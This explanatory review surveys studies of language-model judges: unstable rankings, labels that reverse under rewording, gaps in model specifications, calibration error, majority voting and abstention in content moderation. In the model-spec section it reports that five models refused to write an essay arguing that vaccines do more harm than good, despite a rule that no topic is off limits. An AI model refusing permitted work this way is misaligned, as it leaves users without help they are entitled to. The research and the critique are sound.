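Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus random noise could account for the choices of seven open models. Under that hypothesis, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed. In dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice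 a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. These rankings can reflect different ways of guessing rather than competing values, because the same pattern appeared on questions of fact. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people took the equivalent of about five rankings, even though there is only one correct order of cities by population. But a single ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's choices on the driverless-car dilemmas.

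A model's moral priorities can also depend on which option comes first. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty or physical care. In 60% of the 60 sets of choices, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking of the principles, compared with about one in 400 if the answers were coin flips. But the models followed their ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 13% of the sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

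A model that favoured the first option could also produce a tidy ranking if the options in each pair followed the order of a fixed list, but the ranking would reverse when the researchers swapped the options. Grok's ranking nearly reversed in one set. Averaging over all the sets and both orders hid this problem, and four of the five models appeared to share almost the same priorities, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious.

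A ranking that stays the same when the items are presented in a different order would be good evidence that a model has a scale, but Wasson and colleagues mostly didn't find such rankings. However, their models answered without reasoning first, and there may be no common scale for comparing a betrayal with an insult to religion. Ranking comments by hostility should be easier. None of these studies ran the clean version of the test, which would have a model repeatedly rank and classify borderline posts.

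### The same question in other words

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed check can settle, such as "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those that need judgment, such as "the disclosure is adequate". Many of the conditions came from the EU's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (the body that oversees US brokers), and the rules for an AI agent that handles credit.

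"Needs judgment" is itself a vague category. The models agreed almost perfectly on two sets of clear cases, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.99, but much less on the regulatory texts, where kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.50.

Rhodes then reworded the conditions without changing their meaning and counted how often each model contradicted its own label. The borderline conditions were those the four models had disagreed on, and the controls were those they had all agreed on. One rewording method used paraphrases that another model, Claude Haiku, had written and checked. The other wrapped each condition in neutral phrases from a fixed template.

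| Model | Paraphrase: borderline | Paraphrase: control | Template: borderline | Template: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

The template results support Rhodes's argument most strongly for Opus and GPT-4o. Under the same templates, Sonnet was barely less stable on borderline conditions than on controls, and Llama was more stable on borderline conditions. Rhodes reports this openly, treats the reversals as supporting evidence, and presents the disagreement between models as the main finding.

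Ordinary variation between runs probably explains little of the effect. The models ran at temperature zero, and when Rhodes repeated the original requests months later, Opus, GPT-4o and Llama gave the same label 97% to 99% of the time. Borderline conditions were presumably less stable than average, but it would be surprising if a third of them changed.

Paraphrases are a less reliable test than templates when the words are vague. "Suitable" and "appropriate" may be interchangeable in every clear case but differ slightly in a borderline one, so a judge with a firm standard could reasonably change its answer. Changing the template keeps the condition's wording the same, which makes the reversals by Opus and GPT-4o harder to justify.

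A verdict that reverses when a harmless phrase is added still doesn't prove that a value is missing. The phrase might slightly change the model's estimate of the case, which is enough to reverse the verdict near a firm line, or it might move the line itself. One test is whether a given template pushes borderline labels in the same direction, as a moved line would, or pushes different conditions in different directions. GPT-4o may be an example of a moved line. It originally answered "needs judgment" for more than 80% of the regulatory conditions, and Rhodes thinks this strong lean made it look stable under paraphrase until the templates changed its answers.

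### What happens when the rule is more exact?

If a model's answers are inconsistent because its instructions don't say where the line is, clearer instructions should make them more consistent. Rhodes tested this by adding a four-step procedure, five rules for doubtful cases and eight worked examples to the instructions. Rhodes decided before the test that a drop of more than five percentage points in the share of contested conditions would support the objection that the original instructions had been too vague.

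The share of contested conditions fell from 65% to 34% on the AI Act (30.9 points) and from 52% to 32% on the FINRA guidance (19.6 points). So the objection was largely right about the disagreement. On the credit agent's rules, the share stayed at 33% because twelve conditions stopped being contested and twelve others became contested.

A unanimous answer can still be wrong. On the regulatory texts, 71 conditions went from contested to unanimous, and Rhodes compared the new consensus on these with reference labels.

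| How to label the 71 conditions | Matches the reference labels |
|---|---|
| Majority of the four models, original instructions | 49.3% |
| Unanimous answer, longer instructions | 57.7% |
| Always answer "a fixed check settles it" | 74.6% |

The longer instructions helped a little compared with the 49.3% that the same models scored on the same 71 conditions without them, but the models still did worse than they would have by giving one answer every time. The 88.8% they scored where they had agreed without the longer instructions is not a fair comparison, because those conditions were easier.

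In 29 of the 30 errors, the models answered "needs judgment" for a condition that was labelled in the reference set as not needing it. The longer instructions had evidently made the models more likely to give that answer. When several judges all become more likely to give the same answer, they agree more often, even if none of them has become better at telling the cases apart. Gupta and Tanwisuth's more exact prompts had much the same effect on refusals.

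Rhodes also replaced the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones and left the rest of the instructions unchanged. With the new examples, 58 conditions became unanimous, about 50 of which were among the original 71, and the consensus matched the reference labels 75.9% of the time. Rhodes had predicted a match rate below 70%, and calls the benefit of a detailed rule a lottery because it depends on which examples the rule's author happens to choose.

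This is probably the study's best evidence for the missing-values interpretation. A model with its own settled standard should respond the same way to two sets of correct examples, but these models seem to have decided where to draw the line partly from the examples. But people do this too, often reasonably, because two sets of correct examples can leave borderline cases undecided and still suggest different places to draw the line.

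More detail doesn't always make a model more consistent, either. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions*, Santos (2026) found that Llama 3 8B disagreed with itself on 4.2% of texts without a definition of hate speech, 6.6% with one from Bulgarian law and 4.8% with Reddit's. These differences are small and come from one old model, and Santos simulated the repeated runs from the model's probabilities.

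### Is the disagreement a fault or humility?

Rhodes rejects the explanation that the models in the study disagreed because the conditions were unclear and they were right to be unsure. If that were the reason, the models would hedge, none would lean consistently one way, they would have trouble across the whole range and not only in the middle, and each would draw the line in the same place when the wording changed.

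The models' lack of hedging is weak evidence, because the instructions forbade hedging. A model that was 51% sure had to answer as flatly as one that was 99% sure. Vagueness would also cause trouble in the middle, where the borderline cases are. Judges with different but acceptable thresholds will lean in different directions, as the students who sorted furniture and fruit did. The opposite leanings also didn't reappear when Rhodes used one person's labels for 53 FINRA rules. The models still disagreed a lot, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.48, but all four leaned towards "needs judgment".

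The reversals under rewording are better evidence of a fault, at least for the models that showed them clearly. Appropriate uncertainty about a condition doesn't explain why a model would change its label when a neutral phrase is added around the condition.

The accuracy figures are also weak because a language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory texts. The 57.7% therefore measures agreement with another model's labels, on conditions where models are known to disagree. If some of the 71 conditions are absolute borderline cases, no label for them is correct. Rhodes concedes that some contested conditions probably have no correct label, and replies that a single model's confident label is then meaningless. That is a good reason not to rely on one model, but it doesn't show that all of the disagreement is a fault.

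Rhodes found that variation across repeated runs did not reveal which conditions need judgment. In a test of 20 conditions, a model read the relevant facts from simulated records of the credit agent's work, five times per record at temperature 1. The readings never varied for 9 of the 13 conditions that a fixed check could settle, and for 5 of the 7 that needed judgment. For example, the model gave the same answer every time about whether the agent had given "restructuring advice", although deciding what counts as advice takes judgment. No way of scoring the variation separated the two groups better than chance.

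Twenty conditions are too few to be conclusive, and Rhodes notes that the strict output format may have suppressed variation. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating steady answers as a sign that a rule sets a clear boundary.

### When the gap is in the written rules

The missing line may be a gap in the policy rather than in the model. Bluesky's policy, for instance, doesn't say how much blurring separates "sexual" from "porn". In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in AI companies' specifications for their models by finding requests to which models respond very differently.

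Researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity", and had models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers sent more than 300,000 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. For each request, they calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

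One test of whether this disagreement pointed to problems in a specification used three models to check the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published one. The majority of the three decided whether to flag a response as breaking the rules or as unclear.

| | Random requests | Requests that divided the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five responses flagged | 23.9% | 82.1% |
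| All five flagged | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the bottom row. If the rules are clear, five very different responses should usually include one that complies, so when all five fail, the rules may leave no way to comply. Among requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed, the share with all five responses flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Some of these requests exposed contradictions in the rules. For example, when a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, helping can break a safety rule, while refusing can break the rule to "assume best intentions".

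But the top row rose almost as steeply as the bottom one. Among requests with at least one flagged response, all five responses were flagged in 4.6% of the random requests and 6.2% of the divisive ones, a small difference. Much of the increase may therefore come from divisive requests being harder to answer well, whether or not the rules contradict each other. Even at the highest levels of disagreement, about 90% of requests had at least one response that passed.

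Disagreement can also reveal a gap in the specification when every response passes. All the OpenAI models refused to help a user build a weapon for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The specification didn't favour either kind of refusal. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the rules are clear, either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the researchers think this refusal conflicts with a rule that no topic is off limits.

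The three models that checked compliance often disagreed as well, with a kappa of 0.42. One request was for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated the response acceptable because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out established theories. A more exact rule about omissions might settle that disagreement.

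Disagreement between models is therefore a good way to find passages that deserve a second look, but a person still has to work out what is wrong with them. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues caution that models may also diverge because of differences in training data and methods, not only because of gaps in the specification.

Where a specification leaves a gap, training may still give a model priorities. In the study, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, and Gemini and Grok more often stressed emotional depth. The study didn't compare repeated runs of the same model, so it doesn't show whether a model would apply its priorities the same way a second time.

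## When is a wavering model miscalibrated?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the posts on which it is 80% confident, about 80% of its verdicts should be correct:

P(verdict is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

Researchers can't check this directly, because few posts get exactly the same confidence. They usually estimate it with the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) sets out. They sort the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

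ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model judges ten posts:

| Confidence | Posts | Correct verdicts | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 8 points |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points |

The error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the model is overconfident by 11 points on average. But ten posts are far too few for a real test. If the model had been right about one more post in the top row, the error would be 0.06.

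A model can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If half of all posts are harmful, a model that gives every post a 50% chance of being harmful has a calibration error of zero, but its estimates don't distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones.

### Three different faults

People use "miscalibrated" for three faults, but strictly it means only that a model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Hu found that all six general-purpose open models in the main comparison were overconfident. The models judged about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, and their calibration errors, based on the probabilities of the two answer options, ranged from 0.126 to 0.368.

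Hu corrected much of this by fitting one temperature per model. The method divides the gap between the scores for the two answers by a constant, just as the temperature setting does when a model samples its answer. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 9 lowers a confidence of 99% to 62%. The correction cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size. It changed no verdicts, because dividing the gap doesn't change which answer scores higher. If a site drew its verdicts at random from the corrected probabilities, the model would contradict itself more often than before.

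A model can also have its cutoff in the wrong place. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), people labelled 46 of 500 Bengali social media posts hateful, while four chatbots each labelled between 9 and 26 hateful. A model with a misplaced cutoff can still give the same answer every time, and correcting its confidence won't move the cutoff.

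The remaining fault is noise in applying a cutoff, as with the chemistry grader whose probabilities drifted across 0.5 between runs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses statistical methods developed for exams to distinguish instability from a scale that differs from people's. Of the seven judges it tested, some were sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and others rated quality on a different scale from people. More detailed instructions made the unstable judges more consistent, while adjusting the rating scale brought the others' ratings closer to human ones.

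### Wavering and well calibrated

Suppose 60% of raters call a sarcastic post harmful. One model answers yes in 60% of runs, and another answers yes every time. If we treat a model's share of yes answers as its confidence, the wavering model matches the raters exactly and the steady one is off by 40 points.

But the steady model gives better individual verdicts. Its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time, compared with 52% for the wavering model (0.6² + 0.4²). A site that needs one verdict per post would do best with a model that always answers yes and reports 60% confidence. So a steady answer is a sign of miscalibration only if the model also reports too much confidence, or if users see only the answer and reasonably take it as certain.

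Whether the steady model is miscalibrated depends on what counts as correct. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that if the majority label is the standard, a model with 100% confidence in that label for such a post has no calibration error. Its confidence still doesn't reflect the 40% of people who disagree.

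### What should count as correct?

A borderline case may have no correct verdict, or it may have one that nobody can know. Either way, researchers need something other than the correct verdict to score a model against.

Rater shares don't require a correct verdict, and they allow a check on a single post, whereas ordinary calibration needs a whole group. But the share depends on who the raters are, and it combines settled differences between people with each person's wavering. Small panels are also imprecise. If 60% of a population would call a post harmful, the share in a panel of five will miss that figure by 17 points on average, so even a perfect model would appear to be wrong.

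Expert rulings give one label per case, so calibration can be measured in the ordinary way. Experts should rule that about 60% of the posts to which a model gives a 60% chance of being harmful are harmful. Experts usually know the policy better than crowdworkers do, but that may not help much on cases the policy leaves open. When two researchers reviewed disagreements over "rude" posts on Bluesky, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. A model that fails to predict an expert's ruling this week hasn't made much of a mistake if the expert would rule differently next week.

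What the policy's author intended is the most relevant standard for a site, because its moderators are usually asking what should count as harmful under the policy. This standard can also show that a whole panel of raters has misunderstood a rule. However, the author may never have thought about the case. Asking them then produces a new decision, and it would be unfair to fault the model's earlier confidence for not anticipating it. Asking the author would therefore be a poor test of calibration, though a good way to improve the policy.

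The choice makes a large difference in practice. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, models labelled tweets and stated their confidence, and the researchers compared the same confidence scores with four standards:

| Standard | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| The same model under a different task design | 0.050–0.059 |
| The same model, run again | 0.074–0.096 |
| The majority of human raters | 0.111 for hate speech, 0.160 for offensive language |
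| One human rater | 0.163 for hate speech, 0.218 for offensive language |

So the confidence scores predicted how the model would answer next time better than they predicted how a person would answer. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets that the models labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

### How well calibrated are moderation models?

Guard models, which developers train to separate safe from unsafe content, tend to be better calibrated than general-purpose ones. In Hu's comparison, four guards had average errors between 0.076 and 0.178, against 0.205 for the general models. Some of the guards had trained on data that overlapped with the test, but without those results the guards' average error was still 0.13. Good calibration didn't guarantee good moderation, since one of the four, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful texts.

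*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 0.0875 for its own guard, the lowest in its comparison. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard was wrong with more than 90% confidence much more often than the study's own guard, and a review of only low-confidence cases would miss those mistakes.

When a guard model reasons before giving a verdict, its confidence scores can become almost useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that only gives a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 0.043, which fitting a temperature reduced to 0.015. The reasoning guard gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly zero or one. When limited to flagging 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content,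 because it produced hardly any intermediate scores at which to set a stricter cutoff. Another run on the same case might still reach the opposite verdict with an equally extreme score.

These figures mostly describe fairly clear cases. Hu, for example, left out statements from one collection if people had given them the middle toxicity rating. Calibration is probably worse on borderline posts. *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that models detecting offensive language were often overconfident on the items that divided annotators.

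### Do yes-shares match people's votes?

Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They used two methods to estimate the share of people who would answer yes. In one, the model estimated the share directly. In the other, it predicted the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted the yes answers.

The stated shares were closer to the real ones in 98% of comparisons on the most divisive items. This doesn't quite show that a model's wavering is a poor guide to human disagreement, because the sampling question asked for the most likely label. A model that predicted that label perfectly would give the same answer all ten times, even on a post that split people 60 to 40. A fairer test would ask the model for its own verdict each time.

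The stated shares weren't very accurate either. On the divisive hate-speech posts, even the best set-up was off by 17.0 points on average. Between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority on each of these posts, so answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 16.7 points. The comparison is a little harsh, because the models weren't told that the researchers had picked the posts for being divisive.

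Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models on the divisive items, winning 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. In a sample of the reasoning that Ni and colleagues read, these models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models discussed people's different backgrounds more. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer reasoning models may have the same problem if their training also rewards a single right answer.

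### Is one confident reading a harm in itself?

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model can do harm by settling a contested term, even if its verdict is defensible. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning. The phrase covers vagueness as well as ambiguity.

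For example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts", because state law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case. Once the model answers yes or no, the book is classified, and nobody sees that it was a hard case or why. A policy that defines "harmful content" carefully can still leave many such cases, and a model that must label each one makes a value judgment that looks like a simple application of the rule.

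People and institutions also settle vague terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models do so on a much larger scale and that users tend to treat a model's answer as final. They add that a court's interpretation, unlike a model's, comes with reasons, a named author and a chance to appeal. They accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list, such as cutting short people's own deliberation.

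On this view, making models agree could make things worse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles and, in 85% of scenarios, disagreed about what benefits humanity. Its researchers wanted to refine the rules to reduce the disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the disagreement as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too, and think unanimous models would give the false impression that there is a single correct answer.

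The argument is mostly conceptual, and the examples don't measure how much harm occurs. It applies equally to wavering and steady models, since the person whose post disappears sees only one confident verdict either way. Even a well-calibrated "60% harmful" would only partly answer the objection, because it leaves out what counts for and against the post.

### How many votes are enough?

The most common remedy for wavering is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the yes-share on a post is *p*, which is above one half, and the site uses an odd number of runs, *n*. The number of yes answers averages *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The vote goes against the model's lean if the number of yes answers falls below *n*/2. Using the bell curve as an approximation,

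P(the majority matches the lean) ≈ Φ((p − ½)√n / √(p(1 − p)))

For this to reach 95%, the expression inside Φ must be at least 1.645, which gives

n ≈ 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

When *p* is near one half, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to ¼, so the number of runs needed is roughly 0.68 divided by the square of *p*'s distance from one half. Halving that distance quadruples the number of runs needed.

| Yes-share | Runs for a 90% chance of matching the lean | Runs for a 95% chance |
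|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 7 |
| 70% | 9 | 17 |
| 60% | about 40 | about 65 |
| 55% | about 160 | about 270 |
| 51% | about 4,100 | about 6,800 |

At exactly 50%, no number of runs is enough, because there is no lean to find.

Yagubyan recommends far fewer runs. Across 29 pairs of chatbot answers, the majority of 11 trials had, on average, a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The less stable pairs would need more than 50 trials to reach 95%, according to the detailed results. The abstract gives the number as 15, but 15 trials gave those pairs only a 90% chance.

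The formula helps explain why. On the 15 less stable pairs, an average of 23.6% of trials went against the majority. If every pair had split in that proportion, nine trials would have been enough for 95%, but some were much closer to even. With two possible answers and a 54–46 split, a site would need about 420 trials. The 50-trial majority is an unreliable standard for such a pair, since it would fail to favour the more likely answer about a third of the time.

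Yagubyan also calls verdicts that go against the majority incorrect, but the majority of a judge's own answers shows only which way the judge leans. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether voting makes judges more accurate. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the small model Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

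Voting can remove nearly all of a model's wavering but few of its errors. Suppose a model leans toward the right answer on 70% of posts and the wrong one on the rest, and gives the answer it leans toward on 90% of runs. A single run is then right 66% of the time. A majority vote of eleven runs is right about 70% of the time, because voting makes the model give the answer it leans toward more reliably on every post, including those where that answer is wrong. If every run had an independent 66% chance of being right, the vote would be right about 87% of the time.

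Voting therefore hides wavering without correcting confidence. It can even make calibration worse, since a 60–40 split becomes a plain yes. A site can avoid this by recording the split with the verdict. It should also consider whether the extra runs are worthwhile, because most of them go to posts where the model has the least reason to prefer either answer.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

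A site could instead decline to give an automatic verdict when runs disagree. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran four models five times on each of 130 prompts and found that disagreement between runs helped predict wrong answers. The probability that a wrong answer came with more disagreement than a right one, counting ties as half, ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across the models. But the prompts were mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with checkable formats, which all had right answers. In Rhodes's small test, variation between runs didn't reveal which rules needed judgment.

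Running the model five times also misses many unstable posts. If the model answers yes to a post 90% of the time, all five runs will agree on 59% of such posts. If it answers yes 60% of the time, they will still agree on 9%. This may be partly why agreement between five runs was generally the weakest way to find mistakes in Hu's comparison. The probabilities of the answer options worked best for all six general models. Sending reviewers the half of the texts on which the model was least confident cut the error rate on the rest from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo 2.

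Abstention works better when confidence is well calibrated, because the site has to choose how confident the model must be to decide a case itself. *UniGuard* (2026) chose a cutoff that let a small guard model decide at least 80% of cases in development. Without the paper's calibration training, the same cutoff let the model decide only 34–42% of cases on three new tests, which would have left the site to review most of its posts by hand.

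Abstention stops the site from presenting a doubtful verdict as certain, but it doesn't correct the model's confidence. The reviewer who then gets the borderline post may also waver on it.

### Scores and tie-breaks

A graded score can correct a model's confidence if someone checks the score against a suitable standard. A site could report a 60% chance that raters would call a post harmful, and show the post to fewer people instead of removing it. In Hu's comparison, the models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 10, was better calibrated than their answer probabilities but worse at ranking mistakes.

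Scores also vary between runs. Yagubyan estimates that a single score out of 10 had a margin of error of ±1.2 points, and that 45% of the variation in scores was noise. But a change from 5.8 to 6.2 is easier to interpret than a change from no to yes, because the reader can see that the two runs nearly agreed. Reversals happen only when the site uses a cutoff to turn the score into an action.

A fixed tie-break, such as leaving a post up when in doubt, only moves that cutoff. If "in doubt" means a yes-share between 40% and 60%, the site will remove posts above 60% and leave up the rest, so the posts that flip will be those near 60% instead of 50%. This can still be a good rule because it makes clear which mistake the site would rather make, a priority the policy may have lacked. But it doesn't show whether the model's confidence was right.

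Storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical posts would stop the reversals. But it would also preserve whichever answer happened to come first, and a slightly reworded copy could still get the opposite verdict.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a more informative approach from Dave Willner, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the policy's writers, because the policy's wording may need clarifying. Some conflicts will come from a clumsy paraphrase or a model's misreading, so the writers would have to check the cause before changing the rule.
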